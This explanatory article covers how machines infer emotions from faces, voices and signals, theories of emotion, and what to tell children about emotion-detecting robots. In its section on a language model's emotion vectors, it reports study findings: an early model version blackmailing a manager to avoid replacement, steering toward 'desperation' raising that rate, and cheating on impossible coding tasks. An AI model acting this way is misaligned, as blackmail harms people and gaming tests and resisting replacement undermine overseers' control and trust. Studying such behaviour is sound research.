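# Machine detection of human emotions: what robots can infer without feeling, and what to tell children

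## How a machine comes to name an emotion

Automatic emotion recognition is the use of software to name a person's emotion, or rate it on a scale, from their face, voice, words or bodily signals such as the pulse. Shen (2026) notes in *The Body–Algorithm–Emotion Loop* that it is now used in job interviews, classroom monitoring, airport security and cars. It also runs in toys and robots. For example, a classroom robot with a camera in its head might play the words "You look sad" through its loudspeaker when a seven-year-old sits down in front of it. Similar machines exist. According to *Crean un robot con inteligencia emocional para terapias de niños con autismo*, a Spanish news report by Agencia SINC, a team at the national research council CSIC has built a low-cost robot that interprets autistic children's tone of voice and gestures and serves as a kind of co-therapist. Testing began in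 Madrid.

An emotion is a state such as fear or joy that involves an appraisal of what is going on, a change in the body, a tendency to act and usually a feeling. The feeling is what the emotion is like for the person who has it. A cue is anything observable that someone uses as evidence of an emotion, such as a smile, a tone of voice, a word or a pulse. Cameras and microphones record cues, but no sensor exists for feelings. The engineer Rosalind Picard said in a podcast interview (Bartneck, 2022, *The Sad Robot*) that only the person concerned has access to their feelings.

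### From the loudspeaker back to the camera

Before the robot spoke, a sensor recorded the child, software measured a cue in the recording, a detector turned the cue into a label, and another program turned the label into speech. Each step loses information or relies on an assumption, which is easiest to see by working backward from the speech.

A simple robot uses a template such as "You look ___", written by a programmer, and the software fills the gap. In newer robots, a language model, a program that generates text, writes the reply. *Closing the Affective Loop* (2026) describes one such robot, whose reply depends on how the emotion in the speaker's words and face changes over time and on an emotional state that the software assigns to the robot. With either method, the reply tends to leave out the detector's uncertainty. Detectors usually attach a confidence score to each answer, a number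 that need not equal the chance of being right. A detector that scores "sad" at 0.41 and "tired" at 0.38 can lead to "You look sad", just as one that scores "sad" at 0.97 can. The same label can also trigger "You are sad", which is a claim about the child and not only about the child's face.

The label comes from a list that somebody drew up in advance. If the list has no entry for "bored", "hungry" or "thinking hard", a child in one of those states gets the nearest word on it. The detector usually learns to choose a label from examples that people have labelled, so its answer is at best a prediction of what an onlooker would have written down. In the interview with Bartneck, Picard said that if most people would call a face bored or confused, the engineers want the robot to output the same word, but that success at this "does not mean they're reading your underlying feelings". On that account,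 a robot's statement "You look sad" means something like "most people would say that you look sad".

Shen built an art installation that reduces this step to its minimum. A camera tracks the viewer's face, the software computes how far the smile curves, and a threshold that the artist set by hand separates "smiling enough" from "not smiling enough". The screen then shows the verdict next to the viewer's image, as a percentage with the word "Happy". The percentage is actually the software's confidence that a person is there at all, and Shen added the word. The installation has no trained emotion detector, so it is not evidence of how commercial products perform, but it does show how little a viewer can tell from a number and a label on a screen.

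A machine names an emotion from cues it can measure. For faces, the standard vocabulary is the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. FACS divides facial movement into numbered action units (AUs), each the work of one muscle or a few. AU12 pulls the lip corners up, AU6 raises the cheeks, AU1 raises the inner brows, AU4 lowers the brows and AU15 pulls the lip corners down. Psychologists then tied combinations to emotions, such as 6 and 12 to happiness and 1, 4 and 15 to sadness. Coding a movement is a separate step from tying it to an emotion. AU4 belongs to the usual combinations for sadness, fear and anger, and two trained coders can agree that a child's face shows it and still disagree about her mood. Coding one minute of conversation by hand takes an estimated 200 minutes, so researchers had good reason to want software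 for the job.

A detector that works on single images loses information about timing. Picard told Bartneck that a smile that grows slowly tends to go with real joy, while one that appears suddenly is more often polite. A detector may also register AU15 in a child whose mouth turns down at rest, even though she isn't moving any facial muscles.

The last component is the camera, which records one part of the room from one angle in whatever light there is. Software can detect slight changes in skin colour in the video that follow the heartbeat and that people cannot see. But the video does not show that a child quarrelled in the playground ten minutes earlier or slept badly. A teacher who knows about the quarrel has evidence that software cannot recover from the video.

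### Three views of what an emotion is

Whether a turned-down mouth should be labeled "sad" depends partly on what sadness is, which psychologists disagree about. People who build emotion detectors often take a side without noticing when they choose what the detector outputs.

Ekman and his followers hold that a few emotions are basic, usually anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and that each has its own brain mechanism and typical facial expression. On this view, people everywhere should make much the same face for the same emotion and clearly different faces for different ones. When someone doesn't, the theory's defenders attribute it to something outside the emotion, such as politeness rules or self-control. Later versions of the theory are looser, holding that each emotion has a most typical expression and that real expressions vary around it.

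The theory appeals to engineers because it supplies a short list of labels and a picture for each. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, cite Microsoft's Emotion API, which returned eight labels (the six, plus contempt and neutral) and whose description said these emotions were universally communicated by particular facial expressions. They also point to the feelings charts that hang in preschools. The seven-year-old may well have learned from one of these charts the same pairing of faces and emotions that the robot's makers used.

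James Russell replaced the list of emotions with two scales. Valence runs from unpleasant to pleasant and arousal from sleepy to highly activated, so every emotional state is a point on a plane. Fear, for example, is unpleasant and highly aroused, while contentment is pleasant and calm. Some researchers add a scale for how much control the person has over the situation, which helps to separate fear from anger. A detector built this way would give the child two numbers, such as valence −0.6 and arousal −0.4, which fit sadness, boredom and tiredness about equally well. This is less satisfying to hear than "sad", but it may be closer to what can be inferred from a camera image.

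Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion builds on Russell's scales. She proposes that the brain makes an emotion on the spot by combining the state of the body with the situation and with concepts the person has learned. In an example from *Naturalistic multimodal emotion data with deep learning can advance the theoretical understanding*, a brain that anticipates meeting a bear, and the unpleasant state that would follow, may construct the experience as fear. In the same way, a racing heart before a birthday party can become excitement. If Barrett is right, no single facial expression is common to all instances of sadness, and whether an expression is one of sadness depends partly on the situation. According to the theory, as summarised in *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception*, observers make a best guess at the emotion from everything available.

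*Facial Expressions of Emotion* (2019), the supplement to the review by Barrett and colleagues, gives the sharpest comparison of these positions, though it comes from one party to the dispute. It places Russell beside Barrett on the point that matters most for detectors. Both expect one emotion to come with many different faces, and one face to come with different emotions. So a builder who replaces the six labels with two scales, but still assumes that each face has one fixed position on them, has adopted Russell's output format without his view of faces. How well the evidence supports either side is a separate question, though the review concluded against the idea of one diagnostic face per emotion.

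### Picard, Kismet and the early objections

The research field dates from 1995, when Picard named it in *Affective Computing*, a technical report of the MIT Media Lab, and defined it as computing that "relates to, arises from, or influences emotions". A book with the same title followed in 1997. One of her arguments was that patients with certain frontal-lobe damage feel too little and, as a result, struggle with ordinary decisions. For another, she imagined a computer piano teacher, a forerunner of the classroom robot, that could tell interest, pleasure and distress apart and would slow down when the pupil grew frustrated.

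Her report distinguished three things that people conflate in everyday speech: a person's emotional state, their conscious experience of it, and their expression of it, whether deliberate or not. Others can observe only the expression. She wrote that "recognizing emotions" was therefore shorthand for measuring behaviour that corresponds with high probability to an underlying emotion.

She also sketched how a program might do it, with a hidden Markov model. The model has a few states that nobody can observe, such as interest (I), distress (D) and joy (J). It holds the probability of moving from each state to each other one, and the probability of each observation, for example a feature of the voice (V), given the state. An algorithm then finds the sequence of states that best explains a series of observations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a flat voice has probability 0.5 in distress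 and 0.3 in interest, and that a child who was interested a moment ago stays so with probability 0.8 and slips into distress with probability 0.1. Then

interest: Pr(I|I) × O(V|I) = 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24

distress: Pr(D|I) × O(V|D) = 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05

and the program outputs "interest", although a flat voice taken alone fits distress better. The model's knowledge of the past corrects the single cue. It can still choose only among the states its designer supplied.

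Picard also proposed that a computer that infers people's emotions should display its inferences, so that those people can see them and engineers can find faults. By that standard, a robot that says its label aloud does better than one that only stores it.

Cynthia Breazeal, also at MIT, put sensing and expression into one body. Her robot Kismet, built in the late 1990s, was a head about one and a half times the size of an adult's, with four cameras, a microphone on each ear and 15 motors in the face alone. *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots* (Breazeal, 2003) describes how its speech recogniser classified speech by tone of voice, not by the meaning of the words, as approval, prohibition, attention, comfort or neutral. Comforting and neutral speech were easy to confuse, so the software classified speech as comforting only if Kismet's internal state was already distressed, which reduced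 the errors.

The software computed that internal state by tagging each significant event with three numbers between −1250 and +1250, for arousal, valence and stance (whether to approach or retreat). A toy that came too close too fast got 1200, −1000 and −1000. Processes named after Ekman's six emotions then competed, and the winner set the robot's face, posture and voice. When nobody had offered Kismet a toy for a long time, "sorrow" could win, and the robot made a sad face that Breazeal had designed to bring people over. Kismet used Ekman's list and Russell's scales together without trouble. Breazeal put "emotion" in quotation marks where she meant an analogy with animals and people.

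Picard (2003), in *Affective computing*, answered six objections to the field that Eva Hudlicka had written as devil's advocate. Two of them were that the relevant signals are too many and too hard to reach, and that people express emotion too idiosyncratically for a machine to detect it. Picard replied with an experiment on one person, recorded over several weeks with four skin-surface sensors. Her group's algorithms told eight emotions apart with 81% accuracy, against 12.5% for guessing. She warned that this did not mean computers could recognise people's emotions with 80% accuracy, because the program had only to choose among eight options. She compared it to early speech recognisers that could tell eight spoken digits apart. The readings for the same emotion also differed more from day to day than the readings for different emotions did within a day, which partly supports the second objection.

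Picard answered the complaint that science understands emotion too poorly to model it by pointing out that engineers had built useful vision systems without a full theory of human sight. She answered the complaint that computers lack bodies by noting that cartoon characters express emotion well without human bodies. She said the hard part is timing. Microsoft's animated paperclip, for example, smiled at people who were trying to switch it off. Hudlicka's last objection was that computers need not copy human emotion, just as aeroplanes do not flap their wings. Picard granted that intelligence might not require emotion, but held that some machines would still work better with a few emotional abilities.

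Her reply on privacy is the weakest of the six for a classroom. She argued that there is nothing wrong with noticing your boss's anger when he shouts at you, since he plainly wants you to notice, but that secretly detecting emotions for bad ends would be different. A seven-year-old in front of a camera fits neither case, because she isn't trying to show the robot how she feels, and she may mind being read even if nobody has bad intentions.

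### Three questions about one sentence

When a machine names an emotion, we can ask whether it read the cue correctly, whether the cue shows that emotion, and whether the machine has an emotion itself. For a kind teacher who notices a child's face, the answer to all three questions can be yes, since she sees the face accurately, rightly takes it for sadness and feels something in response. For a robot, the answer can be yes to one question and no to another.

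Suppose the child is working out a long word. Her brows and the corners of her mouth are down, and the software measures both movements exactly as a trained FACS coder would. But she is concentrating and quite content. A better camera would not keep the robot from calling her sad, because it has already measured her face correctly and the mistake is in treating those movements as signs of sadness.

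Now suppose her cat died that morning. She is sad and her mouth shows it, but her chin is propped on her hand, and the software mistakes the shadow of her fingers for a smile. The robot says, "You look happy." Her face did show the emotion, but the machine misread it, a fault that engineers can work on. Errors can also cancel out. If her face had shown no emotion and the software had mistaken the shadow for a turned-down mouth, "You look sad" would have been true by luck, and a test that counted only correct answers would have marked it as a success.

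Whether the machine has an emotion of its own is a separate question from both. With the sad child, every step may work, and the robot would still play the same words in the same tone to a photograph of her. Kismet's "sorrow" could switch on with no human face in view. Lola Cañamero, who builds emotion models for robots, told Bartneck that a robot's controller may contain something functionally equivalent to an emotional system. Anyone who calls that an emotion can say a machine has emotions even if it has detected none in anyone else. Whether such a machine would feel anything is a further question, and Picard doubted it from the start. In 2003 she pointed out that the Macintosh of the day smiled every time it started up, and few people took the smile as a sign of feeling.

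## Does recognising an emotion require feeling it?

People often argue that a machine cannot recognise sadness because it has never been sad. Tuschling and Weber-Guskar, in *Normative Issues of Affective Computing*, note that many still regard experiencing emotions, understanding them in others and empathising as abilities only humans have. The argument claims that recognising an emotion requires being able to feel it, and that machines feel nothing. Psychologists have tested the first claim on people who lack a particular feeling or cannot make the facial expression that goes with it. The second is harder to test, and recent research on language models has complicated it.

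### Simulation and inference

There are two accounts of how a teacher realises that the seven-year-old is sad. On the simulation account, the teacher's brain partly reproduces the child's state, so she enters a state like sadness herself and attributes it to the child. On the inference account, she has learned that certain faces and situations usually go with sadness, and she applies that knowledge. She does not need to become sad, any more than a doctor needs to have had measles to recognise the rash.

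Supporters of simulation, such as the philosopher Alvin Goldman, have considered several mechanisms. The teacher's brain might try out an emotion, work out which facial expression it would produce, compare that with the child's face, and try another emotion if the two don't match. Alternatively, her facial muscles might copy the child's expression very slightly, bringing on a trace of the emotion, which she then identifies in herself. In a variant, her muscles don't move, but her brain represents the bodily state as if they had. The simplest proposal, unmediated resonance, is that seeing a sad face directly activates the brain areas that are active when the teacher is sad.

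Facial muscles respond to other people's expressions within about a second, often too faintly to see. In *When You're Smiling*, Benuzzi, Ballotta and colleagues (2023) asked 26 women to pose a happy, disgusted or neutral face and then look at a photograph that blended happiness and disgust in roughly equal parts. Posing either emotion made the women more likely to say they saw it in the photograph. This shows that people's own expressions can sway their judgement, but not that they make it more accurate, because an evenly blended face has no right answer. An earlier experiment by Wood and colleagues, which Benuzzi and colleagues cite, bears more directly on accuracy. People who wore a gel mask that stopped them from moving their faces became worse at telling an expression from similar-looking ones.

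People's use of simulation counts against a machine only if simulation is necessary for recognising emotions, rather than just helpful. If nobody could recognise sadness without partly reproducing it, a detector without emotions could at best copy the answers of people who can. If people mostly infer sadness instead, a detector does a cruder version of what the teacher does. People may also use both routes. One person who reads an emotion well without being able to have it would show that simulation isn't necessary.

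### People who cannot feel pain

People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare hereditary disorder of the small nerve fibres that carry pain signals, come close to being that person. In *Is pain the price of empathy?*, Danziger, Prkachin and Willer (2006) tested whether people with the condition could perceive pain in others. Pain is not on Ekman's list of basic emotions, but it has a recognisable facial expression, and researchers can check that someone does not feel it. According to *Misery and Empathy* (2006), The Neurocritic's blog post on the study, the twelve patients showed no discomfort, grimace or withdrawal when the researchers pricked them, pinched them, pressed hard on their limbs or applied temperatures of 0 and 50 °C.

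The patients and a large control group then took three tests. They rated from 1 to 10 how much pain other people would feel in situations described in words, such as a mosquito bite or having a tooth drilled without a painkiller. They judged pain from facial expressions. They also watched amateur videos of accidents, such as a gymnast falling from a horizontal bar, and rated the injured person's pain without seeing the person's face or hearing any cries.

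The patients did about as well as the controls on the descriptions and the faces, but they gave the videos lower and more varied ratings and reacted to them with less distress. The patients' judgements were strongly related to their scores on a questionnaire about emotional empathy, while the controls' were not.

The result for faces matters most for detectors because it shows that people can read the expression of a state they have hardly ever been in. They had presumably learned what pain looks like by watching others, as the inference account predicts. The result for the videos gives more support to simulation. When a person in trouble shows no sign of pain, knowing from experience what a fall on the back is like seems to help observers recognise it. A classroom robot would face the same problem with a child who has fallen off a chair and is hiding her face.

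Danziger's group later scanned the brains of 13 patients and 13 controls while they watched painful scenes. According to The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, the controls seemed to simulate the pain in a more bodily way than the patients did. Patients with higher empathy scores showed more activity in midline brain regions that people use to take another person's perspective. The researchers suggested that the patients made up for the missing simulation by working out what the other person was going through.

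These patients provide only limited evidence about machines. They cannot feel pain, but they can feel grief, fear and embarrassment, and they might use a general sense of distress in place of pain. No experiment on people can remove all feelings and leave the ability to sort faces intact. The patients are therefore evidence that recognising a feeling doesn't require having that same feeling, but weaker evidence that it doesn't require any feeling at all.

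### Fear, and where SM was looking

The case psychologists cite most often on the other side is a woman known as SM. Disease destroyed her amygdala, an almond-shaped structure deep in each half of the brain that plays a part in fear. Adolphs, Tranel and colleagues (1994), in *Impaired recognition of emotion in facial expressions following bilateral damage*, concluded that damage restricted to the amygdala causes very specific problems in recognising emotions from faces. SM had trouble recognising fear. Researchers also found it difficult to make her afraid, although her other emotions were normal. The simulation account predicts that a person who rarely feels fear cannot see it in others.

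Ten years later the same laboratory found a different explanation. *A mechanism for impaired fear recognition after amygdala damage* (2005) reported that SM did not look at people's eyes of her own accord. She neglected the eyes in every expression, but this impaired her recognition of fear most, because the eyes are the most important feature for identifying it. When the researchers told her to look at the eyes, her recognition of fearful faces became entirely normal. If she had needed to reproduce fear to recognise it, an instruction about where to look should not have been enough.

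Two further findings weaken the link between the amygdala, feeling fear and recognising it in others. *Recognition of facial emotion in nine individuals* reports that nine people with damage to both amygdalae took the same test, and their recognition of fear ranged from severely impaired to essentially normal. As a group they did worse than the controls, and most of them also had trouble with other negative emotions. *Internally and externally generated emotions in people with acquired brain injury* summarises a study by Feinstein and colleagues in which three people with such damage inhaled carbon dioxide and all had panic attacks. One possible reason is that the gas acts through signals from inside the body, while earlier experiments had used frightening sights and sounds. So SM's case is poor evidence for the simulation account, but it isn't a clear case of recognition without feeling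 either, because people with her kind of brain damage can be terrified under some conditions.

### Faces that cannot move

If the teacher recognises sadness by copying the child's expression, people who have never been able to move their faces should do badly. People with Moebius syndrome, a rare condition, are born with severe or complete paralysis on both sides of the face. Early studies of whether they can recognise expressions gave inconsistent results, partly because most tested only a few adults. One study with a considerable number of adult patients found no deficit, but the article *Autonomic Responses to Emotional Stimuli in Children Affected by Facial Palsy* criticises it for assessing the patients only indirectly.

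*Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports a stricter test, in which eleven people with Moebius syndrome and 25 young, highly educated controls did five difficult expression tasks. Four of the eleven did worse than the controls on one task, four did worse on several, and three kept up with them on all five.

Although most of the group fell short, the three exceptions are enough to count against the theory under test, which implies that everybody without motor representations of facial expressions should be less efficient at recognising them. The other eight may also have fallen short for other reasons. Moebius syndrome often comes with visual problems, and most people with it can hardly move their eyes sideways. *First Report of Generalized Face Processing Difficulties in Möbius Sequence* found that people with the condition also had trouble with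 faces in general. The controls also did better on two of the tasks than earlier published norms.

The best evidence for simulation from Moebius syndrome comes from children. In *Children with facial paralysis due to Moebius syndrome exhibit reduced autonomic modulation*, researchers showed moving facial expressions to 13 children with the syndrome and 16 without, all about nine years old. They measured changes in facial temperature and in the link between breathing and heart rate, which reflect arousal. Both responses were weaker in the children with paralysis, who also had a mild deficit in recognising emotions. One explanation is that mimicry normally helps people recognise emotions, but adults with the syndrome have had time to learn to rely mostly on inference instead.

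Evidence from Moebius syndrome tests only the versions of the simulation account that involve copying faces. Supporters of unmediated resonance can say that the brain reproduces the emotion without involving the face. The main evidence for that version concerns disgust.

### Disgust, the strongest case for simulation

Disgust is easier to study than most emotions because researchers can trigger it in a brain scanner with a bad smell. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* (Bastiaansen, Thioux and Keysers, 2009), a review by researchers who favour simulation, describes how Wicker and colleagues did this in 2003. They puffed unpleasant odours into a mask worn by the volunteers. In another condition, the volunteers only watched films of an actor sniffing the contents of a glass and looking disgusted. An area at the front of the left insula (a fold of cortex behind the temple) and the tissue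 next to it responded in both conditions. Wicker's group concluded that "observing an emotion activates the neural representation of that emotion" (quoted in the essay *Both of Us Disgusted in My Insula*).

The scans show overlap, but a single unit of a brain image is usually about three millimetres across and contains a great many neurons. Bastiaansen and colleagues point out, in discussing similar studies of movement, that the same unit can respond in two conditions because different neurons within it are active. The scans also cannot show whether the volunteers needed this activity to recognise the actor's disgust.

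Studies of people with brain damage give better evidence on that point. Two patients with damage to this part of the insula, one known as NK, could not feel disgust and also had trouble recognising it in others. People with Huntington's disease, Wilson's disease or obsessive-compulsive disorder, all of which can affect the insula, can have similar trouble. A large study of patients with brain damage found that recognising emotions from faces requires the areas that represent the body's own sensations and the cortex around the insula.

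NK's double deficit fits the simulation account well, but it has other possible explanations. The damage may have disrupted two separate abilities that depend on the same brain area. It could also have impaired his concept of disgust, which would make him worse at feeling, naming and recognising disgust even if he had never used the feeling to recognise it. SM's case shows why such alternatives matter, because her similar pair of deficits turned out to depend on where she looked. In a thesis chapter on fear, disgust and anger, the philosopher Yousefi Heris argues that emotion recognition is not simulation at all. A more cautious conclusion is that simulation probably contributes to how people recognise some emotions, most plausibly disgust, but nobody has shown it to be the only way.

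### The smoke alarm

A smoke alarm detects fires without burning. The argument from indication generalises this: an instrument can detect a state if its signal depends on the state in the right way, whatever the instrument is like inside. More exactly, a signal is evidence of a state when it is more likely with the state than without it:

Pr(signal | state) > Pr(signal | no state)

An instrument can provide evidence of a state without being in that state. If, hypothetically, a robot outputs "sad" for 60% of sad children and 10% of other children, its output is evidence of sadness even if the robot has no emotions. If people could recognise an emotion only by simulating it themselves, a machine could still use another method, just as a thermometer registers a fever without being ill.

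There are two good objections. First, the alarm responds to smoke rather than fire, so burnt toast also sets it off. Its usefulness depends on how reliably smoke indicates fire, and the robot's depends on how reliably faces indicate emotions, which is an empirical question about people. Second, somebody has to know what a fire is. The engineers who built the alarm knew, and they tested it on real fires. Similarly, the people who labelled the training examples for an emotion detector had felt sad themselves and used the word accordingly. The detector doesn't need to feel sadness, but its labels would mean little if nobody had ever felt it.

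So detecting an emotion does not require feeling it, but detection is a modest achievement. People who object that machines cannot "really" recognise emotions usually take recognition to involve more than detection.

Understanding a child's sadness includes knowing what sadness is usually about, what makes it better or worse, and what a sad child is likely to do next. A detector that maps mouth shapes to six words has none of this knowledge. But much of it does not seem to require the feeling, because the patients who could not feel pain knew as well as anyone how much a drilled tooth hurts. Philosophers who think concepts are embodied would object that the concept of sadness consists partly of bodily simulations, so a system without a body has at best part of it. Gentry's *Constructing Embodied Emotion with Language* describes Fred Adams's 2010 reply that, if this were so, people with certain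 sensory and motor impairments should be worse at sorting things into categories. The results on Moebius syndrome are mixed, so philosophers still disagree. Still, a person who has been sad knows what sadness feels like, which a complete list of its causes and effects would leave out.

The phrase "simulating an emotion" has two meanings. In the simulation account, it means partly going through another person's state to recognise it. In robotics, it usually means displaying an emotion, as Kismet did when its software selected the sad face. A robot can display an emotion without going through any part of another person's state. For example, a programmer can write a rule that makes it lower its head when a child cries.

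Empathising goes further still. The questionnaire that Danziger and colleagues used measures a tendency to share other people's feelings, and in everyday speech empathy also implies caring about the person. Some developers call their products empathic, a term that Tuschling and Weber-Guskar describe as much contested, and the makers of the companion app Nomi advertise a companion with a soul. A robot can help a sad child without sharing her feelings, for example by alerting the teacher, just as some fire alarms call the fire brigade. But nothing matters to the alarm, and if a robot detects the child's sadness, that is no reason to think her sadness matters to the robot. Whether anything could matter to a machine depends on whether machines can have emotions.

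### Can a machine have emotions?

It is reasonable to assume that the classroom robot feels nothing. This is harder to establish for machines in general, because philosophers and psychologists disagree about what an emotion is and there is no accepted test for feeling.

Functionalists define an emotion by what causes it, how it changes the rest of the system and what behaviour it leads to, regardless of what the system is made of. On this view, fear is roughly a state that is caused by threats, directs attention to them and makes escape more likely, and a machine with such a state has fear. Nautilus' *Artificial Emotions* (2013) gives an example from Mehdi Dastani, a computer scientist at Utrecht who formalised 22 emotions for use in software. A robot without emotions might keep banging into an obstacle, while one with something like sadness about its lack of progress would eventually give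 up and do something else. Tuschling and Weber-Guskar mention a robot for a journey to Mars whose built-in "fear" should make it very cautious.

This makes emotions fairly easy to have, which some people regard as an advantage and others as a reason to reject the theory. The psychologist Arvid Kappas told Nautilus that a computer could be as emotional as a crocodile, a fish or even a dog, but that its emotions would probably be "machine emotions and not human emotions", because robots have machine bodies. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux separated the emotion, a bodily state that helps an organism survive, from the feeling, the conscious interpretation of that state. Tuschling and Weber-Guskar observe that builders of emotional machines have modelled functions of emotions, such as their connection to evaluation and action, and have not tried to reproduce how emotions feel.

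The opposing case starts from the body, which has to keep its temperature, blood sugar and many other quantities within narrow limits to survive. Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio argued in 2019 that feelings are the mental expression of how well this regulation is going. Pain, hunger and fear feel bad because something is at stake for the one who has them. A classroom robot has nothing comparable at stake. It produces the label "sad" whether its battery is full or nearly empty, and its software can run on another machine if the robot breaks.

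Man and Damasio proposed building robots from soft, vulnerable materials that would have to regulate their own condition, and suggested that such machines might develop an equivalent of feeling. But a thermostat also keeps a quantity within limits, and it presumably feels nothing. If regulation alone is not enough, the theory's supporters have to explain what else is needed. If they think the missing ingredient is life itself, they have to explain why a machine that does everything a living body does would still lack it. A functionalist can accept much of the argument, since regulating a body is also a function, and treat it as a list of things that today's robots don't do.

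### Emotion concepts inside a language model

Until recently the question was mostly about simple programs whose designers had written the "emotions" in by hand. Newer robots use language models to write their replies, and nobody designs these models' internal states directly. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, made by their employer, the AI company Anthropic.

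They started with 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each, about characters who felt that emotion. They then fed the stories back in and recorded the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that the network computes as it processes each word. For each emotion they calculated

vector for "sad" = average activation over the sad stories − average activation over the stories for all emotions

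and removed patterns that also appeared in emotionally neutral text. The result is a direction in the space of activations, and the researchers could measure how far the model's activity pointed in that direction at any word of any new text.

The vectors responded to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user cheerfully writes that he has taken some Tylenol, a painkiller, his pain has gone and he would like more. When the researchers changed the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, which is life-threatening, the vector for "terrified" became more active, although the user's words were just as cheerful. A detector that scored only his tone would have output "happy". The arrangement of the vectors also largely fit Russell's theory. Their main direction of variation correlated with people's ratings of valence at 0.81, and the next correlated with ratings of arousal at 0.66. Sofroniew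 and colleagues did not find this surprising, since the model had learned from text written by people.

The researchers then changed the vectors to test their effects, a technique called steering. In one scenario the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced by another system and had learned that the manager responsible was having an affair. An early version of the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate to as much as 72%, while adding the "calm" vector reduced it. Adding the "desperate" vector also increased cheating on programming tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, sometimes without any sign of emotion in the text.

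Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and state that their findings do not imply that the model has any subjective experience. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, repeats this.

The researchers found that the model uses one set of vectors for the emotions of whoever is speaking and another, almost unrelated set for those of the other party. They had expected that it might represent its own emotions differently from the user's. When a sad user writes, the model's activity moves in the same direction as when the assistant character writes something sad. This resembles the simulation account, in which one mechanism serves both for having an emotion and for recognising it. But the simulation account starts from an emotion the observer can have, and the model learned its vectors from text about other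 people, before it had any character of its own to play. A shared representation can therefore come from learning about emotions, as the inference account would predict.

The vectors also differ from human emotions in how long they last. A person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The vectors mostly tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the words coming next, and when the researchers looked for a lasting emotional state in one character, they found no convincing evidence of one. They point out that the model can use earlier words at any point, so a lasting mood may be unnecessary.

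The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) argue in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* that the name "functional emotions" claims too much. They do not object to the lack of a body, facial expressions or even conscious feeling. In their view, emotions serve to interpret a situation in light of one's concerns and to reorganise the whole system in response. Fear, for instance, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act. They grant that the model does something like interpreting a situation this way. But they argue that its vectors do not reorganise the whole system and merely change what it is likely to write next, as any other feature of the context would.

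They also object that a consistent vector for each emotion looks more like a concept than an emotion, since studies of the human brain have not found a consistent pattern for each emotion. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Sofroniew and colleagues obtained each vector by averaging over 1,200 stories, which gives one vector per emotion however much the individual cases vary. They also describe the vectors as representations of emotion concepts, so the disagreement is mainly about the word "functional".

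The argument about reorganisation is more serious because it depends on something researchers could measure. Goldenberg and Gross would accept that a language model has emotions if its emotion-like states produced sustained changes in its attention, processing speed and kinds of response. They compare this to a frightened crowd, whose attention narrows and whose decisions speed up even though the fear is spread over many bodies. Their claim that the model shows no such changes rests mostly on the fact that the network runs the same fixed sequence of computations for every word. The steering experiments measured preferences and behaviour and were not designed to detect a narrowing of attention.

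Asking the model whether it has feelings would not help much, because training can change the answer. The researchers asked how it felt about the possibility of Anthropic no longer using it. The response from the version trained only to predict text was that it was not sure and had no strong sense of self-preservation. After further training, the output was that, if it had something like continuous experience, there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". The same training had made the "brooding" vector more active and the "cheerful" one less. A robot that tells a child "I feel sad too" may likewise be repeating what its training favoured, and it could produce that sentence whether or not it felt anything.

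## How closely faces, voices and bodies track feelings

The builder of a robot that tells a child "You look sad" has to choose which cues the software will use from her face, pulse, tone of voice and words. Each cue sometimes accompanies sadness, but its usefulness depends on how often it does so and how often it appears in children who aren't sad. Researchers have studied this much more thoroughly for faces than for the other cues.

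### Two numbers for every cue

Reliability is the share of cases with the emotion in which the cue appears. Specificity is the share of cases without the emotion in which the cue is absent:

reliability = Pr(cue | emotion)

specificity = Pr(no cue | no emotion)

A cue can have high reliability but low specificity, or the reverse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 children in a playground are sad. All 10 are breathing, so breathing has a reliability of 100% as a cue to sadness, but the other 90 are breathing too, so its specificity is zero. Two of the sad children are crying, and so is one of the others, who has grazed her knee. Crying therefore has a reliability of only 20% but a specificity of about 99%. A robot that used crying as its only cue would miss most of the sad children but would rarely mistake another child for sad. A turned-down mouth might fall in between, appearing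 on 6 of the 10 sad children and 30 of the other 90.

The strength of a cue as evidence of sadness is its frequency among sad children divided by its frequency among the others. In this playground, crying is 18 times as common among the sad children, a turned-down mouth is 1.8 times as common, and breathing is equally common. Telling a child "You look sad" because her mouth is turned down claims that she is probably sad. Barrett and colleagues call this step from cue to emotion a reverse inference, and it depends on both the ratio and how common sadness is among the children.

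Researchers have no instrument that shows when a person feels an emotion, so they have to establish it in other ways. Some assume in advance that, for example, a spider causes fear. Others ask onlookers, and most ask the people themselves, who may not have noticed the emotion or may lack words for it. Every figure for how well a cue tracks an emotion therefore measures how well the cue agrees with somebody's judgement.

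### What faces do during an emotion

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, by Barrett and colleagues, uses a rough scale for how closely facial expressions track emotions: 70% or more is strong, 40 to 69% is moderate and 20 to 39% is weak. It also reports a meta-analysis that pooled 76 earlier studies of 4,487 people in total. On average, people made the expected face in 22% of emotional episodes. The average for individual emotions ranged from 11% to 35%, so none reached the moderate level.

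People expect an angry person to scowl, lowering the brows and tightening the lips. According to Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, earlier studies found that people scowl in about 30% of cases of anger. The magazine article *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions* gives a figure of about 35% for people in urban cultures. At either rate, a robot that looks for scowls will miss roughly two out of three angry children.

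How often an emotion occurs with its expected facial expression depends on how much of that expression researchers require. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021), in *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, ran three analyses on the six emotions on Ekman's list. When they counted only complete expressions, the average co-occurrence with the emotion was .13, or about one episode in eight if read as a proportion. When they also accepted partial expressions, it rose to .23. The correlation between how strongly people said they felt an emotion and how strongly they showed the expected face averaged .30. The match was closest for disgust and weakest for surprise. Results also varied between samples, which suggests that the link itself changes with the people and the situation.

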